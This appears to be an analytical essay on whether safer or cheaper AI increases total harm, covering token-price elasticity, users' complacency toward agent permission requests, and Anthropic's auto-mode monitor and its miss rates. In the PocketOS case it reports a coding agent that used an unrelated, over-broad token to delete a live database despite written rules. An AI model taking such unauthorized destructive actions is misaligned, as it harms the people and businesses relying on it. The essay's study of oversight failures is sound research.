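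An earlier projection was about 29,000 cancers from scans performed in 2007. Growth of 30 per cent would raise that only to about 38,000. Most of the remaining gap to 103,000 must come from other differences, such as more detailed dose records and different assumptions about which scans to count, so the two projections do not show that harm more than tripled. Both also extrapolate from the known effects of larger radiation doses to the smaller doses of a scan, and nobody can identify which individual cancers a scan caused.

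CT is good evidence that a tiny risk per use can add up to a large total, but it does not show that safer scanners increased total harm. Doctors order more scans mostly because the pictures are fast, detailed and easy to obtain. A scan that finds internal bleeding or an early tumour can also save the patient's life, so it matters how many of the added scans doctors could have avoided without missing anything important.

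### Flood walls

Flood walls mainly affect how much a flood can damage. A wall or levee (an embankment beside a river) stops small and medium floods, which makes the land behind it look safe to build on. A flood large enough to overtop or break the wall then reaches far more property than it would have before. The geographer Gilbert White made this argument in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), which describes flood losses as "largely acts of man".

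Suppose a river floods a town once every ten years on average and does $20 million of damage each time, for an expected loss of $2 million a year. A levee then cuts the chance of a flood to one in a hundred a year. If nobody builds anything new, the expected loss falls to $200,000 a year. If new building raises the damage from a flood to $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, half the original. If the damage grows tenfold, to $200 million, the expected loss is back to $2 million a year, and if it reaches $300 million, the expected loss is $3 million a year, more than before the levee.

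Residents would learn little from experience about the town's growing expected losses. If the chance of a flood is one in a hundred each year, there is a 74 per cent chance of no flood during a 30-year mortgage. Most households would see only the benefit of the levee, and the town's record would look excellent. The losses are also correlated, because one breach can flood every house behind the levee on the same day.

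Flood planners sometimes justify levees partly by the new development they will allow. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved new levees around the city. Raymond Burby reported in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) that only 21 per cent of the benefits used to justify the project came from protecting existing development, while 79 per cent was to come from development that the levees would make possible. Builders put up new neighbourhoods on some of the newly protected land, and many flooded when levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

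The planners' reasoning had some merit, because the gains from having somewhere to live and work may exceed the expected flood losses. But it is wrong if they count the value of the new buildings and leave out the damage when the levee fails. It is also hard to tell how much of the rise in flood losses is due to levees, because cities grow and property becomes more valuable in places without levees too.

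The nearest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that stops common, minor failures and so encourages a company to connect an agent to more valuable systems.

### Changes in rate, volume, stakes and total

The table expresses each case as H = N × p × s. Where a record counts only one type of harm, such as deaths, the stakes are fixed by definition. The flood figures come from the example with $300 million of damage, and the rest come from real records or projections.

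| Case | Failure rate (p) | Volume (N) | Stakes (s) | Total harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US roads, 1923–1972 | Deaths per mile down 79% | Miles up nearly 15-fold | Fixed | Deaths up about threefold |
| US roads, 1972–1992 | Deaths per mile down 60% | Miles up 78% | Fixed | Deaths down 29% |
| Stricter US seat-belt laws | No clear rise in risky driving | Not measured; results are per mile | Deaths per crash down | Occupant deaths per mile down 5–9% |
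| NASCAR head-and-neck restraint | Accidents per race up | Not measured; results are per race | Driver injuries per accident sharply down | Serious driver injuries almost eliminated; risk to bystanders up |
| Gallbladder surgery, Maryland | Deaths per operation down 33% | Operations up 28% | Fixed | Deaths down about 15%, not statistically significant |
| Bile duct injuries, Ontario | Injuries per operation up threefold | Operations up 30% | Fixed | Injuries up nearly fourfold |
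| CT scans, US, 2007–2023 | Trend in dose per scan unclear | Examinations up 30% | Fixed | Trend unclear; about 103,000 projected cancers from 2023 scans |
| Flood wall (hypothetical) | Chance of a flood down 90% | One town throughout | Damage per flood up 15-fold | Expected loss up 50% |

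## Whether cheaper AI is used more

Cheaper AI could raise total harm by increasing use, as growth in driving raised road deaths before 1972. But most published evidence on AI prices is about whether total spending will keep rising, because investors want to know whether sales can pay for the data centres. Spending rises after a price cut only if the price elasticity of demand is above one.

Risk depends on how much AI is used. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of a bank with $2 million to spend on AI contract review. If the vendor cuts its token prices tenfold and the budget stays the same, the bank can review ten times as many contracts. The elasticity is exactly one, and the vendor earns nothing extra. But if the failure rate and the stakes don't change, the bank has ten times as many harmful failures.

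The table shows the effects of a tenfold price cut at different elasticities. The last column shows how far the failure rate would have to fall to keep total harm constant if the stakes stayed the same.

| Price elasticity | Use | Total spending | Fall in failure rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 90% | None |
| 0.3 | 2 times as high | Down 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | Down 68% | 68% |
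| 1 | 10 times as high | Unchanged | 90% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high | 97% |

The name "Jevons paradox" adds to the confusion, because the paradox concerns total computing, which corresponds to coal in Jevons's example. Total harm depends on how much AI is used, which corresponds to iron output and grows whenever buyers respond at all to a lower price. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, notes that the volume of artificial light rose 25,000-fold while revenue stayed flat as a share of GDP. If AI followed the same path, investors would be disappointed, but the volume of use would still be enormous.

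### Buyers who switch sellers

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025) made one of the most careful estimates of how buyers respond to token prices. They collected prices and daily token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models, and checked many of their other findings against customer records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

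Comparing different models understates how much price affects use, because better models cost more and also attract more use. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of only 0.55. Demirer and colleagues therefore studied open-source models, which any company with enough computing power can download and run. Several providers often sell the same model at different prices, so buyers can choose a cheaper provider without getting a worse model. Comparing only providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08.

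The preferred estimate, 1.11, also allows for lasting differences between providers and for daily changes in each model's popularity. When a provider's price falls by 1 per cent relative to its rivals' prices for the same model, the provider sells about 1.1 per cent more tokens. Given the statistical error, the true figure is probably between roughly 0.7 and 1.5, so it could be above or below one.

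This estimate overstates how much a price cut expands the whole market. Suppose 20 providers each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and gains 12 million tokens a day, all from the other 19. Its own elasticity is about 1.1, but total use is still 2 billion tokens a day, so the market's elasticity is zero. Some of the switching happened without a decision by the buyer, because OpenRouter's software can choose a provider automatically and takes price into account.

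The same method can also miss growth in total use, because it compares providers of one model on the same day. If they all cut prices together and total use doubled, the estimate would not change. Daily price movements are also too quick to affect a firm that needs months to decide whether to use AI at all. Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run, but allow that price falls over several years could lead to much more use.

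Model launches give some evidence that cheap models may add more to total use than better models that cost about as much as the ones they replace. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. As its use grew, total use on OpenRouter grew too, and use of other popular models fell little. But the comparison covers only a few launches, and other events in the same weeks could have affected demand.

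### Tokens and spending in 2026

Paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Spending grew 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell by 83 per cent. If the lower price had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be

ε = ln(44) ÷ ln(44/7.6) ≈ 2.2

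But during the year models also improved, new customers arrived and developers found new uses for agents. If these changes would have raised use tenfold even at January's prices, the lower price accounts for only the remaining 4.4-fold growth. The elasticity is then about 0.8, though the totals are consistent with either figure.

OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to 16 November. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39 per cent while spending hardly changed. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took the flat spending as a sign that Jevons's effect was weakening and described the elasticity as falling closer to zero.

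A value of 1.2 is still much closer to one than to zero. Use was also growing by 39 per cent every four weeks, a rate at which it would double in about eight and a half weeks. If the number of tasks grew at the same rate, the failure rate would have to fall by 28 per cent every four weeks to keep total harm constant.

The average price can also fall when no seller has cut its price. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens from one model at $5 per million and 100 million from another at 50 cents per million. They then increase their use of the cheaper model to 900 million tokens and keep their use of the expensive one the same. The average price falls from $2.75 to 95 cents per million and total use rises fivefold, which gives a measured elasticity of about 1.5 even though neither model's price changed.

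This effect could be large on OpenRouter. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) found that about 80 per cent of its volume went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3 per cent to models that cost $5 or more. Dubach reports that among larger companies, models with freely available weights handle 19 per cent of tokens but receive 4 per cent of spending. Spending figures therefore understate how much cheap models are used, and these models can still make harmful mistakes.

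OpenRouter's paid figures exclude subscriptions, free models and purchases made directly from AI companies. Its customers are mostly developers whose software calls models automatically, so tokens probably make up much of their costs. Cheaper tokens would probably increase use less in an office where a person checks every answer, because tokens are only a small part of the total cost there.

Records from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, show a similar pattern. Its customers' token use rose 85-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, while their AI spending rose 29-fold. In another comparison from the same data, use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, from which Tunguz calculates an elasticity of 4.3. That calculation uses a price fall of 43 per cent, but dividing spending by use gives a fall of 58 per cent, which would lower the elasticity to about 2.8. Neither estimate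 adjusts for growth in use from causes other than price, and Ramp's records omit many large contracts not paid for by card.

Company revenue has the same problem. Tunguz notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 per cent after Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025, and takes this as a sign that the elasticity is well above one. But the model was also new, so some customers may have bought it for its abilities rather than its lower price. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023 and that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. These changes cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity either.

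### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A temporary discount on some models comes closer to an experiment. OpenAI launched three GPT-5.6 models, Terra, Luna and Sol, on 9 July 2026, and discounted Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August. For most of that period, Terra cost 60 per cent less than before and Luna 90 per cent less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use during the promotion rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna compared with the 19 days before it, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price.

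The lower prices caused most of the growth in use of Terra and Luna. The implied price elasticities of demand are about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, but each is for a single model and includes customers who switched from other models.

Terra and Luna's share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9. OpenRouter treats this as evidence that most of the gain came from competitors, but shares add up to 100 per cent, so a rise in one model's share lowers the combined share of the others even if nobody switches.

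Suppose that out of every 1,000 tokens before the promotion, 7 went to Terra and Luna and 993 to other models. If customers only switched models, Terra and Luna would get 78 and the others 922. If all the growth came from new use, Terra and Luna could get 84 while the others stayed at 993, for a total of 1,077. Terra and Luna's share is 7.8 per cent in both cases.

Token volumes are more informative than shares. During the promotion, use of other companies' models rose slightly overall, although use of Anthropic's fell. Use of OpenAI's other models fell only a little. This suggests that much of the growth was new to OpenRouter. However, paid use on the platform grew by an average of about 25 per cent every 19 days during 2026, so use of competing models might have grown faster without the promotion. Some of the new tokens may also have come from customers who switched from buying directly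 from OpenAI to get the discount.

In the six days after the promotion ended, daily token use of Terra and Luna averaged 1.38 times its level during the promotion, even though only 32 per cent of the customers who had tried them came back. Those who did were evidently much heavier users than average. The models were probably still cheaper than at launch, because OpenAI had separately cut its list prices during the promotion, by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. Six days is also a short period. But if customers build a model into their software during a sale, their use may not fall to its old level when the price rises.

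### Google's volume and the price of a fixed capability

Google has published one of the clearest long-running records of AI use. According to Dubach, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. The monthly total grew 6.7-fold in the second year, which implies roughly 49-fold growth in the first. The part that Google sells to developers grew more slowly, rising 4.6-fold from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later.

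The larger series covers all of Google's products, many of which, such as search, are free to users. A lower cost per token doesn't change the price for those users, but it makes it cheaper for Google to add AI to more products. Volume can then rise without any user deciding to use more AI. If the number of tasks had also grown 6.7-fold in a year, the failure rate would have had to fall by 85 per cent to keep the number of failures constant.

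Over the same period, the price of a given level of ability fell quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Dubach cites an estimate by MIT researchers that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and one by the research group Epoch AI that the cost per task at fixed performance falls about thirteenfold.

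Throughout 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million tokens for the text they sent to models and $2 to $4 for the text they received. Older levels of ability became much cheaper, but customers moved to better models and kept paying about the same per token. Use still grew rapidly that year, so a falling average price cannot have been the main reason for the growth. The average price on OpenRouter did not drop sharply until 2026.

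When AI gets cheaper, customers can therefore give the same kind of model more tasks, which raises N, or pay for a more capable model and use it for work they would not have given the old one. The better model may fail less often on any given task, but the new tasks may be harder or have higher stakes. A forecast based only on the price of GPT-4-level performance would miss this second response. It would also miss the rising cost of using the best models, as each generation is larger and reasons for longer. The MIT researchers put this increase at 3- to 18-fold a year on standard tests.

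### Agents designed for cheap tokens

Cheaper tokens can also change how developers build software. When tokens are expensive, a developer may send each question to a model once and accept the answer. Lower prices let the developer build an agent that makes a plan, looks up documents, tries several solutions and checks the result. The software then uses more tokens per request, so demand for tokens is higher at any given price.

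Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model this choice. A firm produces an amount of output Y and chooses how complex to make its agent, d, where complexity includes reasoning steps, memory and tools. Its token use is

Q = Y × (1 + ξd)

where ξ is the number of extra tokens that complexity adds. Complexity also multiplies the model's useful ability by 1 + φd^ν, where φ measures how much complexity helps and ν is between 0 and 1, so each addition helps less than the one before. The firm adds complexity until the next addition would cost as much in tokens as it is worth in output. When the price of tokens falls, that point moves further out.

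Total token use therefore grows for two reasons. The firm produces more output, and each unit of output takes more tokens.

In these equations, when tokens are already very cheap and the price of the firm's product stays fixed, the firm spends a constant share of that price on tokens. A tenfold cut in the token price then leads it to use ten times as many tokens per unit of output, and output grows by a factor of 10^ν. The elasticity of total token use is 1 + ν, which is above one, so spending on tokens rises as they get cheaper.

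With ν at 0.5, a tenfold price cut raises output about 3.2-fold and token use about 32-fold, so using tokens to measure the growth in tasks would overstate it tenfold. If the firm's customers did not want more of its product, token use would still rise as the agent became more complex, but the number of tasks would stay the same.

Zhang and Zhang call this a structural Jevons paradox because it comes from redesigning the software, not only from buying more of the same service. They also expect developers to switch suddenly from simple prompts to agents once the price falls far enough. Their equations alone produce a gradual change, and a sudden switch would need another cause, such as a fixed cost of rebuilding the software.

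The model shows how demand could respond strongly to price over several years, but not that demand has done so. Its central result holds only if developers change their designs enough when prices fall, and the paper does not measure how much they change them. The mechanism is compatible with the low short-run estimates because Demirer and colleagues compared providers from one day to the next, which leaves developers no time to redesign their software.

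### Counting actions instead of tokens

Token use grows for reasons that have very different effects on risk. It can be split into three factors:

tokens = tasks × actions per task × tokens per action

More tasks create more chances of failure, and so do more actions if each can cause harm. More tokens per action may only mean that the model does more reasoning before it acts, which can lower the failure rate. According to Dubach, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens on a standard set of tests at its highest effort setting, about ten times as many as at low effort. A company that switched from low to maximum effort would increase its token use by about as much for the same work.

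Agents can also use more tokens because they reread their own history. Suppose each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens, and the agent processes everything so far at every step. A 10-step task then uses 55,000 tokens, and a 20-step task uses 210,000, almost four times as many. Developers can reduce this by shortening the history, and providers often charge less for repeated text, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine token use or spending.

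Counting requests to a model avoids some of these problems, because each request counts once however long the model's reasoning is. But an agent may make hundreds of requests to complete one task, and most of them may only read a file or revise a plan.

A better measure of N for forecasting harm would be the number of actions that change something outside the model, such as making a payment, sending a message, deleting a file or adding code to a product. Companies could count these actions from the logs of the tools their agents use. They would also need to group them by type and by the amount at stake, since a $10 refund and a $10 million transfer can take the same number of tokens.

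How far AI's failure rate needs to fall can depend greatly on whether use is measured in tokens or actions. If actions had grown 44-fold, as paid tokens on OpenRouter did, the failure rate per action would have had to fall by about 98 per cent to keep total harm constant. If tokens per action had risen tenfold over the same period, actions would have grown only 4.4-fold, and a fall of 77 per cent would have been enough.

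## How trust leads users to give agents more permissions

An agent's mistake does no harm if someone stops the dangerous action first. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. The rate of harmful failures therefore depended partly on how carefully people read these requests.

New users tend to read an agent's permission requests. Nearly all the requests prove harmless, so users start to skim them, then approve them without reading, and finally tell the agent to stop asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved them by default, with some overlap. A third had become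 less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of a fast tool.

It can be sensible to approve requests without reading them. Suppose reading one takes ten seconds, which costs 17 cents at $60 an hour, and one request in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage. Reading then saves at most 10 cents per request on average. If the same mistake could destroy a database worth $100,000, reading would be worth up to $10 per request. A long run of harmless requests is evidence that failures are rare, but it is little evidence of how much harm a failure would do. Users who judge only by the agent's record may therefore stop reading requests for work where they should continue.

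Human-factors researchers use the term "automation complacency" for when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and so misses failures. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

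Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code cannot replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not compensate with more safeguards.

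Some requests for approval are hard to judge even for users who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

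### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Growing trust is probably not the only reason. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to switch to the setting they had wanted from the start. The data also covered only accounts opened since September 2025, and people who ran 750 sessions within a few months may have been unusually keen on automation to begin with.

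Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That can work well when an agent misunderstands a task and spends ten minutes on the wrong files, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes seconds. Most interruptions were probably not about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

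Agents' longest unattended turns grew longer between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady and did not jump with each new model release, which suggests that users' habits, more ambitious tasks or changes to the product contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled within weeks, so newcomers may have lowered the figure.

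Some of the relaxation in oversight matched a real improvement in the agents. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions are not a sign of carelessness if the agent needs less correction.

Anthropic also used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Most were low-risk, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the actions, though the method tended to overestimate this. The figure was 67 per cent for complex work and 87 per cent for the simplest tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

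Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At the same rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take an average of four irreversible ones.

### People compared with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of these requests with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision with data on how people had handled the requests.

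Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking for permission, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

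Most requests were probably safe and deserved approval, so the 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that people had stopped reading them. A better clue is that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and there are far fewer of them, so people may still use their judgement when a request is clear enough to assess.

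To test attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with the research on complacency.

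Auto mode stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. Using both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 per cent, with auto mode alone, to 89.6 per cent. Both would have missed the remaining 110 commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database is at risk. The commands were also chosen to be obviously dangerous, and agents' real mistakes can be subtler. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tested the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The post described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for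 people who carefully approve every action, and recommended against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

Independent research also found that people approve actions they should stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background who wrote their own rules for an agent, covering things like spending money or deleting files, and supervised a simulated day of its actions. Their rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either deciding on each action individually or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions.

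### How much use could grow before the gain was lost

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

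The break-even growth is 6.3 ÷ 2.4, or about 2.6-fold. Anthropic reports that business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. If use grew by the same 25 per cent, total harm would be

1.25 × 2.4 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 0.48

times its previous level, a fall of about half. On these figures, people used only a small part of the safety gain to do more work, much as most drivers gave up less than half the benefit of safer cars.

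However, the number of pull requests may be a poor measure of how much the agents do. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The engineer said this kind of work was possible only with auto mode. A night of experiments could involve thousands of actions but produce only three pull requests.

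The ninefold figure, by contrast, may overstate the growth in actions, because an agent that used to pause every minute and now pauses every nine minutes may be doing the same work while asking fewer questions. The actual growth is probably between the two figures, but neither source reports it. The table compares total harm with its level under manual approval for several rates of growth.

| Growth in use | Total harm, same stakes | Total harm, stakes doubled |
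|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 0.48 times | 0.95 times |
| 2.6-fold | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 4-fold | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 9-fold | 3.4 times | 6.9 times |

The 2.6-fold break-even is uncertain because it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 2,000 of every million auto-mode sessions, 63 sessions per million would be seriously harmful with manual approval and 48 per million in auto mode. The break-even growth would then be only 1.3-fold. If it flagged auto-mode sessions half as often as manual ones, the break-even would be more than fivefold.

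Users also chose which mode to work in, and some kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when people are good at checking, which would exaggerate auto mode's advantage. But auto-mode sessions may also be longer. If so, a comparison per action would favour auto mode more than the comparison per session does.

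Auto mode's effect on risk also depends on what users would have done without it. For a user who had switched off all checks, auto mode adds one and is therefore safer, unless it encourages much more or much riskier use. Gusto adopted it partly because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks. A user who had carefully read every request could lose protection. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. It does not report measuring whether the stakes of users' work changed.

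### The PocketOS deletion

Besides approval, an agent is limited by its access, meaning what it is technically able to do. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the software when it had a problem with its login details, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and nine seconds later the live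 database and the backups stored with it were gone.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

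Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. He said Railway also offered narrower tokens but had not made the choice obvious, whereas Crane wrote that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. Both agree that the token had far more power than its purpose required. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but commands sent by programs took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to those commands.

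The PocketOS case only partly fits the pattern in which trust leads to fewer checks. Crane relied on a leading model and on written safety rules, which the agent broke. But Crane did not knowingly give the agent power over the live database after a run of good results, and wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

A request for approval might not have prevented the deletion either, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that the volume held live data. A token that worked only for web addresses would have stopped the command whether or not anyone was paying attention. The 48-hour delay instead lowers the harm from a deletion, even if deletions remain just as common.

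### Incident counts

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469. A separate OECD monitor also lists it, as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), so adding the two collections together would count it twice. The OECD's AI-generated summary mentions significant data loss. PocketOS's customers did lose data that weekend, but Railway recovered it, so the summary overstates the permanent damage.

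In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. These cases show that agents can do serious damage quickly, but not how often this happens.

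To calculate a failure rate from a count of accidents, a researcher also needs the number of tasks or actions, which has grown very fast. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June that its coding agent had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February. If reported accidents had tripled in those months while use rose sixfold, the failure rate would have halved. The number of actions may have grown even faster than the number of users if each user also gave the agent more to do.

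Total harm depends on how many accidents happen, whatever the rate, but the databases include only accidents that somebody reported. If there are 1,000 accidental deletions in a year and 2 per cent of them reach a database, the count is 20. The count rises to 60 if deletions triple, but also if deletions stay the same and the reporting rate rises to 6 per cent. Reporting could also fall once deleted folders are no longer news.

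It is hard to tell which permissions are dangerous without knowing how often users grant them. Users had turned off approval in 80 of the 290 cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, or 28 per cent. That share would suggest a large added risk if 5 per cent of all agent sessions ran without approval, but no added risk if 28 per cent did. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that started without checks is not a fair comparison, because it comes from one product and a different set of users.

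Hosting companies could collect better figures. Railway, for example, could count how many deletions customers undo within 48 hours and divide by all deletions. This would give a total and a rate without relying on accident reports, although it would miss mistakes that customers noticed too late.

### Whether the stakes rise too

Users who give agents more permissions after good experiences raise the stakes only if they also give the agents more dangerous work. A developer can, for example, let an agent run freely on a test copy of a program, where the worst outcome is an hour of lost work.

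Many users say they set firm limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent said they would never give it root access, which means full control of a computer. About three quarters said they read requests more carefully when these would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. The customers in Vorwerck's account describe similar habits. The Gusto engineer checks live infrastructure by hand, and a manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve emails or messages to other people.

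But 57 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. People may also be wrong about what they have granted, as Crane was, and a survey would not detect this. Someone could answer that they would never give an agent control of a live database without knowing that a token on their computer already gives it that control.

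Wu and colleagues' results suggest that neither higher stakes nor knowing about problems with agents reliably makes people more careful. In their survey, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

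Developers gave agents somewhat less freedom on sensitive work. In the same survey, 39 per cent allowed high autonomy for security and compliance, compared with 53 per cent for testing. But the type of activity explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between developers explained 28 per cent. The survey questioned volunteers at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether any of them had given agents higher-stakes work because an agent had performed well.

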